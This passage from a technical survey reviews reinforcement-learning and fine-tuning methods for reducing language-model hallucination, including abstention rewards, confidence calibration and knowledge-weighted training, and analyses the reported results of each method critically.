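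Retracted statements are the hardest case for such checks. A chain of reasoning that proposes a false fact and then rejects it ends up asserting nothing false, but Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorize the rejected fact anyway. FSPO would penalise the sentence that proposed the fact, which should discourage memorization. But Atmakuru and Goyal point out that penalising every false statement might also stop models from trying out and rejecting ideas, which is part of what makes long reasoning useful in mathematics and programming.

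## Rewards for abstaining and for accurate confidence

Rewards based on individual claims mostly affect the content of a model's answers. Its incentive to abstain depends on how the reward for abstaining compares with the reward for a wrong answer. If both rewards are zero, reinforcement learning makes models abstain less than they did before training. Developers can change this by penalising wrong answers, or they can have the model state its confidence and reward it when that confidence matches its accuracy.

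### Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces refusals

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used PPO and rewarded only correct final answers. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: word problems with missing information, factual questions such as where all the aliens are located, and competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had rewritten to be unsolvable.

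Refusal rates fell for every model on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the other three models refused at most 1% of either kind of mathematics problem. Every training problem had an answer, so abstaining never earned a reward.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, which o3-mini had created by, for example, deleting a number needed for the solution. On these problems, the model earned the reward only if it refused to answer. The table compares models trained with and without the unsolvable problems. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems, and AMC is a set of 40 competition problems.

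| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | GSM8K accuracy | AMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

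When half of the training problems were unsolvable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. This drop suggests that the model also began to refuse some problems it could have solved, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The results on factual questions don't establish this, because all of those questions were unanswerable, and a model that replied "I don't know" to every one would have scored 100%. The answerable questions in the test came from mathematics and physics. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the training problems that o3-mini had rewritten and accepted only 87%, so training probably rewarded some refusals of solvable problems.

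Noticing that a problem lacks a necessary number is also different from noticing that one doesn't know a fact. Teaching the second skill requires different rewards for wrong answers and abstentions on ordinary questions too.

### How sure a model should be before answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

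$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

This is positive when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0$ the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. With $\lambda=1$ the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, with $\lambda=3$ more than 75%, and with $\lambda=9$ more than 90%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model followed this rule perfectly, its average accuracy on the questions it answered would also meet the threshold, since each answer's chance of being right would exceed it. Its selective risk would be at most $1/(1+\lambda)$, or 25% when $\lambda=3$. Real models only approximate this, because they misjudge how likely they are to be right.

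In GRPO, the effect on abstentions depends on the other answers in the group. The table shows the advantages for three groups of eight answers.

| Answers in the group | Reward | Right | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | Binary (1 or 0) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | $\lambda=1$ | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstaining | $\lambda=1$ | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
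| 0 right, 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | Binary (1 or 0) | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0 right, 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | $\lambda=1$ | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |

With $\lambda=1$, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right, without anyone labelling the questions in advance. But this works only if the model already abstains sometimes. If none of the eight answers is an abstention, the penalty leaves the advantages the same as with the binary reward.

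### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the reward with $\lambda=1$. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, and two sets that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents and used a language model to grade the answers.

The closest comparison is the same training with a binary reward. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer, averaged over the four sets.

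| Model and setting | Before training: right / wrong / abstained | Binary reward: the same | TruthRL: the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
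| Qwen2.5 7B, without | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

TruthRL reduced errors by more than half in every setting, mainly by making the models abstain. After training, accuracy rose only for Llama with documents and fell by 1 to 4 points in the other three settings. The paper's best-known result comes from the setting where accuracy rose. On CRAG with documents, Llama's error rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and its abstention rate from 7.7% to 24.0%.

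The binary reward produced the most right answers in every setting but almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL avoided three to eight of the binary reward's errors for each right answer it lost. Random abstention would have avoided at most about 2.5 errors for each right answer lost, so the models had some ability to identify which of their answers were doubtful.

Another baseline, R-Tuning, uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. Without documents, the R-Tuning version of Llama abstained almost as often as the TruthRL version (46.6% against 48.5%), but gave far fewer right answers (19.9% against 31.0%) and more wrong ones (33.5% against 20.5%). TruthRL was therefore much better at choosing when to abstain. Also without documents, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers had the worst results, with a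 75.2% error rate and no abstentions.

Training on fresh answers also seems to matter. With documents, DPO on a fixed set of pairs left Llama's average error rate at 51.1%. Repeating DPO with new pairs after each round reduced it to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

This reward helps larger models less. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, the average error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0% and the abstention rate rose from 20.7% to 28.1%. Accuracy barely changed (50.7% to 50.9%), so in aggregate, nearly all of the improvement came from abstentions replacing wrong answers.

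Wei and colleagues also varied what an abstention earns. If it earns $a$ and a wrong answer still costs 1, answering pays when $p>(1+a)/2$. The effect on Llama's answers to CRAG questions with documents followed that prediction:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

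They conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge this by accuracy minus the error rate, which weighs correct answers against errors in the same way as the training reward. If each error subtracts three points instead of one, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores 3.1 per hundred questions, and the model trained with a reward of zero scores −1.6.

The quality of the verifier was critical. When the researchers replaced the language model that graded answers during training with simple rules, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. This is probably because strict rules mark correct answers as wrong if the wording differs from the reference, so abstaining looks like the best choice on nearly every question.

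### Letting the user set the threshold

Because TruthRL fixes $\lambda$ during training, changing the threshold requires training another model. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the required confidence $t$ in the prompt instead, along with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Setting $\lambda$ to this penalty makes the threshold equal to $t$.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on mathematics problems, drawing a random $t$ for each problem and using the matching penalty. The model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt set, and too often even at $t=0$, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once.

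He and colleagues trace the failure to a more specific cause, GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.11 at a target of 10% and 9 at a target of 90%. But in a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of $+1$ and each wrong answer $-1$ after the division at both targets, so the update pushes the model equally hard towards abstaining.

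The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. Groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions retain some information about the target. In the group with two right, four wrong and two abstaining, raising the target from 50% to 90% increases an abstention's advantage from $+0.30$ to $+0.89$. But groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training.

The new method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the group of four wrong answers and four abstentions are then $\pm0.06$ at a target of 10% and $\pm4.5$ at 90%. This restores the difference between targets but creates another problem. At a target of 99%, a wrong answer costs 99 points, so a few questions with high targets can dominate the training. RLEC therefore scales the rewards:

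$$R=\begin{cases}(1-t)^b & \text{right}\\ 0 & \text{abstaining}\\ -t\,(1-t)^{b-1} & \text{wrong}\end{cases}$$

For any given target, all three rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, so the threshold is still $t$. The exponent $b$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so penalties start large, which teaches the model to tell targets apart, and then shrink, which keeps training stable. At a target of 90% with $b=1$, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9.

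To test their explanation, He and colleagues restored the division and left the rest of the method unchanged. The model again abstained about equally often at every target. Doubling the group size to 16 in the original method didn't make the abstention rate differ between targets, and neither did keeping $b$ at 1 throughout. Keeping $b$ at 0 made the rate fluctuate sharply. The team trained each version only once, but the failures fit their explanation well.

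Two Qwen3 models were trained on 30,000 questions, half from mathematics and half from a version of HotpotQA with some of the supporting passages missing. On average over eight tests, raising the target accuracy in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and lowered its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, from about 32% to 19%. The user could therefore control the model's caution, but with a 90% target, only about 81% of its answers were right.

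On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, raising the target accuracy from low values led the model to replace wrong answers with abstentions, while the number of right answers stayed nearly the same. The model responded even to one-percentage-point changes in the target, and its accuracy on the problems it answered generally met the target.

It did much worse on facts recalled from memory. On SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, the 4-billion-parameter model was right on only about 5% of questions when it had to answer. Across ten accuracy targets from 0% to 90%, the accuracy of its answers averaged 38 percentage points below the target in the prompt, compared with 39 points after ordinary binary training.

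He and colleagues also calculate a score that gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over the same targets. On SimpleQA-Verified, RLEC scored $-0.107$ and binary training $-0.213$. RLEC's improvement seems to come mostly from answering fewer questions, since the answers it gave were hardly more accurate. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, higher than both. None of the training questions tested factual recall without documents, which may partly explain these results.

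### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, which leaves the decision about what to trust to the user or to another program. The difficulty is to reward honest confidence without discouraging right answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence $c$ from the usual reward for correctness:

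$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the same quantity that the Brier score averages. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2=2pc-c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $c=p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, suppose the model can choose between an answer that is 80% likely to be right and one that is 30% likely. If it states those probabilities as its confidence, the expected rewards are 0.64 and 0.09. Claiming 90% confidence in the second answer would reduce its expected reward to $-0.27$.

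Without the correctness term, the reward would be only the negative squared error, and the model could get the maximum of zero by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Even with the correctness term, some measures of confidence fail to reward correctness. Damani and colleagues point out that this happens with the log loss, which penalises confident errors without limit. With that loss, an answer that is 50% likely to be right earns $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. A similar guarantee does hold for measures whose penalties are bounded.

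RLCR's reward is closely related to the rewards for abstention. Imagine that a program shows an answer only if the stated confidence is at least $t$, and scores the result as before: $1-t$ if right, $-t$ if wrong and 0 if it withholds the answer. Integrating over all thresholds and doubling the result gives

$$2\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt=2cy-c^2=y-(c-y)^2$$

The last step works because $y$ is either 0 or 1. Rewarding confidence this way is therefore equivalent to rewarding good abstention decisions at every threshold at once. Wu and colleagues arrived at the same reward by starting from abstention decisions, after their attempt to put the threshold in the prompt failed.

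He et al. trained models with RLCR to compare it with their own method. The table pools the questions from all eight tests and uses the score defined above.

| Model | Training | Right when answering everything | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Binary reward | 58.2% | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-30B | Binary reward | 64.0% | 0.195 |
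| Qwen3-30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.261 |

RLCR and RLEC both kept accuracy within a point of ordinary training and improved decisions about which answers to show. RLCR scored higher for the smaller model and RLEC for the larger one, so neither is clearly better. He and colleagues also found that the two methods had similar curves of selective risk against coverage for the larger model.

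The smaller RLCR model reportedly fell short of the required accuracy by 9 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for RLEC. The RLCR figure is probably an artefact of counting accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. A model that answers nothing at the 90% target but meets the other nine targets gets an average shortfall of exactly 9 points. RLCR has this exact shortfall even on GSM8K, where 93% of its answers were right. The model probably never stated a confidence of 90% or more, which would make it too cautious rather than overconfident.

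After RLCR, the model stated its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so a user could not usefully set a threshold between 80% and 90%. As with RLEC, the gains were weakest on recalled facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger model scored $-0.311$ after RLCR and $-0.309$ after binary training.

Wu and colleagues report larger gains for their version, behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and compared a model's ratio of right to wrong answers when it answers everything with the ratio averaged over all thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, abstaining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for their model and 1.2 for GPT-5.

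Random abstention would leave the ratio unchanged, so the small model learned to pick out its wrong answers. But the measure compares each model with itself, and a weaker model has more errors to remove, so a larger gain doesn't mean its answers are more reliable than GPT-5's.

The paper also tests its model on SimpleQA, although the model was trained only on mathematics. Its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its accuracy was much lower. The paper presents this as evidence that awareness of uncertainty transfers between subjects. The evidence is weak, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong can achieve low calibration error by stating the same low confidence every time.

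Their method can also mark doubtful steps within an answer. Deleting single steps from a mathematical solution would make it incoherent, so the model writes the full solution and the interface highlights the steps the model has low confidence in. The model learns its confidence in each step only from whether the final answer is right, without labels for individual steps. The gain was 0.183 on the same logarithmic scale, much smaller than for whole answers but above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.019.

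Training a model to state its confidence may not always be necessary. PPO already trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward. When the reward is for correctness, this prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues found that the critic's estimate is a strong baseline.

### Combining confidence and abstention

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes TruthRL's reward in two ways. It penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones, and it adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how well the model does when it answers the same question.

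The reward for an answer is

$$r=2y-1-0.5\,(c-y)^2$$

The confidence $c$ is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer, not a number the model generates. A wrong answer gets a reward of $-1.41$ when $c=0.9$ and $-1.05$ when $c=0.3$. Right answers get slightly higher rewards when confidence is high.

The reward for an abstention depends on the right and wrong answers among the other samples for that question. Zhang and colleagues treat the model's accuracy on the question as unknown and initially consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $C$ right and $W$ wrong answers, a standard Bayesian calculation gives a Beta distribution for the accuracy, with parameters $1+C$ and $1+W$. If $q$ is the probability that the accuracy is below 50%, an abstention earns

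$$r_{\text{abstain}}=0.5\,(2q-1)$$

If one sampled answer is right and five are wrong, $q$ is 0.94 and the reward for abstaining is $+0.44$. If five are right and one is wrong, $q$ is 0.06 and the reward is $-0.44$. If equal numbers are right and wrong, the reward is 0, as in TruthRL. The reward also depends on the number of samples. If the only sampled answer is wrong, $q$ is just 0.75 and the reward is $+0.25$.

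TruthRL already has a weaker form of this effect, because GRPO compares each abstention's reward with the group's average. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, an abstention has an advantage of $+0.71$ under TruthRL's reward. The adaptive reward raises this to about $+1.03$, if we ignore the confidence penalty.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and gave the models five retrieved Wikipedia passages with each question. They don't report coverage or accuracy over all questions, but both can be calculated from their other scores. The table gives averages over the three tests.

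| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 32.9% | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Binary reward | 53.8% | 46.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthRL | 42.2% | 20.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 39.4% | 35.3% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Binary reward | 55.3% | 44.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | 38.3% | 22.9% | 61.2% |
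| Qwen2.5 7B | CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 59.2% |

For Qwen, CalibraRL gave slightly more right answers and fewer wrong ones than TruthRL. For Llama, it lost about one right answer for each error it removed, which is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good. The paper emphasises the share of given answers that are right and the share of questions without a wrong answer, and both can rise when a model answers fewer questions.

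CalibraRL reduced calibration error relative to the untrained models by 30.8% on average over the two models and three tests, from 0.349 to 0.242. The paper gives no calibration error for TruthRL, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the confidence penalty rather than from reinforcement learning with abstention in general. The measure also excludes questions on which the model abstained. For Llama, coverage fell from 63.5% to 50.2%, and abstaining on the questions with the most overconfident answers would lower the error even if confidence on the remaining questions stayed the same.

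Removing either change made little difference. Llama's error rate was 14.2% with the full method, 15.6% without the confidence penalty, and 16.1% without the adaptive abstention reward. Its accuracy was 1 to 2 points higher in both cases where a change was removed, so here too each change mainly made the model more cautious.

The learned caution carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. Each Llama model trained on Natural Questions or HotpotQA gave more right answers than wrong ones on the two tests it wasn't trained on. But a model trained on TriviaQA, where it could answer most questions correctly, gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA.

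## Weighting fine-tuning examples by what the model knows

Supervised fine-tuning can cause hallucinations because the example answers often contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. Developers can give such examples less weight, remove the unfamiliar facts from them, or limit how much fine-tuning changes the model.

### Learning new facts damages old ones

Lin and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar facts made their models less accurate after training on better-sourced biographies. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such facts directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions made from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?"

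The researchers first measured what the model knew. For each question, they built ten prompts with different worked examples. They took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples from each prompt, then used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

| Category | Right among 10 most likely answers | Right among 160 samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All | Any number | 24% |
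| Maybe known | Some | Any number | 23% |
| Weakly known | None | At least one | 17% |
| Unknown | None | None | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training example, but its test accuracy had fallen, and the drop was larger when the training set contained more unknown facts.

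A simple formula fits the results well. If $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples, then

$$\text{test accuracy (\%)}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

If half the training examples are unknown, a model that has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Learning the unknown ones too should lower its score to 36.4%, which cancels the whole benefit of fine-tuning. Learning unknown examples also lowered scores on kinds of question that did not appear in training, although both coefficients were less than half as large there.

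Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoids most of the damage. But keeping only the facts the model knows best is a mistake. Models trained only on highly known facts reached 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for models trained only on half-remembered ("maybe known") facts. Most of the difference came from test questions that were also "maybe known" (60.1% against 69.9%). Training on these facts seems to help a model recall others like them.

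### Forgetting, and how to limit it

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, interpret this damage as forgetting. They trained models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on highly known facts left out of the training data. The main results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% in the first pass or two, as it learned the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high.

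They found two ways to limit the loss. One is to train only part of the network. A transformer, the design behind these models, alternates between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts, so this method suits fine-tuning that isn't meant to teach facts.

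The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. The researchers train the model for one pass on known facts and freeze a copy of it. They then train on all the examples with an added penalty for drifting from the copy's next-token probabilities:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

The KL term is the same kind of drift penalty that reinforcement learning often uses. The trainer calculates it only on the training examples, so nobody has to list the facts that need protecting.

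| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, with self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary training | About 91% |
| All layers, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the cause by teaching models invented facts. After a model learned that a made-up city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This counts against the idea that new facts use up limited storage. It also counts against the idea that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches the model a habit of answering even when it doesn't know, because the codes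 should have taught that habit too. The best remaining explanation is that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things.

Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Their results therefore provide little evidence about questions the model could never answer, where a habit of guessing would do the most harm.

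The damage was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the model's accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. Accuracy was 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when training changed only the attention layers. An automatic judge rated the self-distilled model's answers slightly higher than those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model, and the attention-only model's answers slightly lower.

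### Weighting examples by sampled answers

Giving doubtful examples less weight is an older idea. Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation in 2020. It drops the training examples with the highest loss, and it made generated news headlines more faithful to their articles. *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts* (Cha and Lee, 2024) used the pretrained model's uncertainty to set the weights. One measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Across 24 models and six datasets, entropy and average token probability nearly always differed between texts the source supported and texts it didn't.

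In a dialogue task where replies had to be based on a supplied passage, weighting by entropy raised one faithfulness score from 0.65 to 0.77, compared with 0.70 for loss truncation. On a medical dataset, entropy weighting left the same score unchanged at 0.79, while weighting by token probability raised it to 0.81. Cha and Lee also found that, as GPT-2 models were fine-tuned, entropy became worse at separating supported from unsupported text and token probability became better, so the best time to set the weights may depend on which measure is used.

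Those weights target text that the source doesn't support. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead targets facts the model can't recall, with a method called knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. Before training, the researchers put each training question to the pretrained model five times, with three different worked examples in the prompt each time. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, compares the five answers with the reference answer. The share it marks correct is the knowledge score, $KS$, and the example's weight in the fine-tuning loss is

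$$w=\frac{5\cdot KS+1}{6}$$

This is the share of answers the model would have got right if it had given a correct sixth answer, so no weight falls to zero. The last column of the table is for the training questions from HaluEval, a general question-answering set, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

| Right answers out of five | $KS$ | Weight | Share of training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
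| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 9% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 12% |

The questions that the model never got right make up almost half of the examples but only about 19% of the total weight.

If $KS$ is 0, the researchers also add a special "I don't know" token to the end of the reference answer, so the model learns to give its best answer and then flag it as doubtful. A user can treat a flagged answer as an abstention, or block the token and use the model normally.

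On HaluEval, 29.8% of the model's answers were right, compared with 31.0% after plain supervised fine-tuning, so the method didn't make the model more accurate. Its benefit is in signalling which answers to doubt. It wrongly flagged 11.4% of its right answers, whereas R-Tuning, which also teaches the model to mark answers to questions it doesn't know, flagged 50.2% of them. The paper's figures imply these totals for 1,000 questions:

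| Training | Right, not flagged | Right, flagged | Wrong, flagged | Wrong, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 310 | 0 | 0 | 690 |
| R-Tuning | 151 | 152 | 624 | 73 |
| Knowledge-weighted | 264 | 34 | 394 | 308 |

R-Tuning flags too many right answers, but it also flags far more of the wrong ones than knowledge weighting does. If a user ignores every flagged answer, R-Tuning leaves 22% of answers (coverage), and 33% of those are wrong (selective risk). Knowledge weighting leaves 57%, and 54% of those are wrong. Knowledge weighting is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. The two methods differ mostly in how readily the model flags an answer, and less in how well it tells right answers from wrong ones.

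The researchers prefer a summary score on which knowledge weighting gets 11.3 and R-Tuning 2.7. That score rewards flags on wrong answers and penalises flags on right ones, but it does not penalise wrong answers without a flag. The plain fine-tuned model, which never flags anything, would score 9.6 by the same formula.

The paper also separates the effect of the weights from that of the token. When trained with the token but equal weights, the Llama model flagged 22.3% of its right answers, twice as many as with the knowledge weights. But the weights seem to reduce flagging in general. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they lowered the share of right answers flagged from 15.6% to 6.5%, and the published figures imply that the share of wrong answers flagged also fell, from about 64% to 40%. A likely reason is that every example containing the token has the lowest weight, so the model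 learns little from the examples that show when to use it.

With the weights but no token, average accuracy over three question sets rose from 38.0% to 39.2% for Llama and from 39.8% to 41.2% for Qwen. Weighting alone may therefore make models slightly more accurate, but adding the token removes most or all of that gain.

The position of the token also matters. When the researchers put it before the answer, the Llama model flagged 26.8% of its right answers on HaluEval, probably because it had to choose whether to flag an answer before generating it. When the token replaced the answer, accuracy dropped to 21.2%.

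The flag marks facts that are hard to recall rather than questions that have no answer. On SelfAware, a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the model flagged 42% of its answers to answerable questions and only 16% of its answers to unanswerable ones.

These weights are static. The researchers compute them from the pretrained model and keep them for all three passes through the data, even though the model may learn some facts and forget others during training. Dynamic weights are more common for preference pairs and sampled answers. The formula also gives the most weight to the best-known facts, although Gekhman and colleagues got better results from half-known ones. The researchers tried equal weights and weights that favour unknown facts, but not weights that favour half-known facts.

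### Rewriting the examples instead

A single weight per example is imprecise for long answers, which can contain nine familiar claims and one unfamiliar one. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed the unfamiliar claims and kept the rest. They started with 3,468 prompts with human-written answers and a pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into claims and turns every claim that needs factual knowledge into five questions. The pretrained model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini writes the questions, judges the model's answers, and then rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. This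 process kept about 79% of the factual claims.

Becker and colleagues compared this with several other ways of preparing the same data. FLAME's fine-tuning step uses the pretrained model's own answers, UNIT-cut removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability, and Evidence Rewrite keeps only the claims in the model's own answers that Wikipedia supports. The researchers tested the trained models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 people, places and other subjects, half of them without a Wikipedia page. The numbers of false claims in the table are calculated from the published shares and rounded.

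| Training answers | Biographies: true / false claims | Biographies refused | WildHalu: true / false claims | WildHalu refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 / 9,000 | 4 | 8,059 / 2,500 | 2 |
| FLAME | 5,066 / 9,800 | 6 | 7,882 / 2,900 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 5,043 / 6,100 | 3 | 8,111 / 1,900 | 0 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 / 5,000 | 6 | 7,842 / 1,900 | 1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 / 2,000 | 252 | 6,157 / 1,200 | 55 |

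Recall Rewrite removed the most false claims, largely because the model refused to write half of the biographies. The biographies it wrote had as many true claims as before (about 10 each) and fewer than half as many false ones (8 instead of 18), though they were probably about better-known people. The paper's factuality score rose from 34 to 76 on biographies, but a refusal counts as a perfect answer. Without the refusals, the score would have risen from about 34 to 52.

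UNIT-cut looks like the better choice for anyone who wants an answer. It removed about a third of the false claims in the biographies and a quarter of those on WildHalu, while losing almost no true ones. FLAME's fine-tuning step made results slightly worse here, probably because the pretrained model's own answers contain many errors.

Becker and colleagues also tested the underlying idea with three versions of the training data. All three had the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary answers, and differed only in the share of factual claims that the model already knew.

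| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | True claims | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
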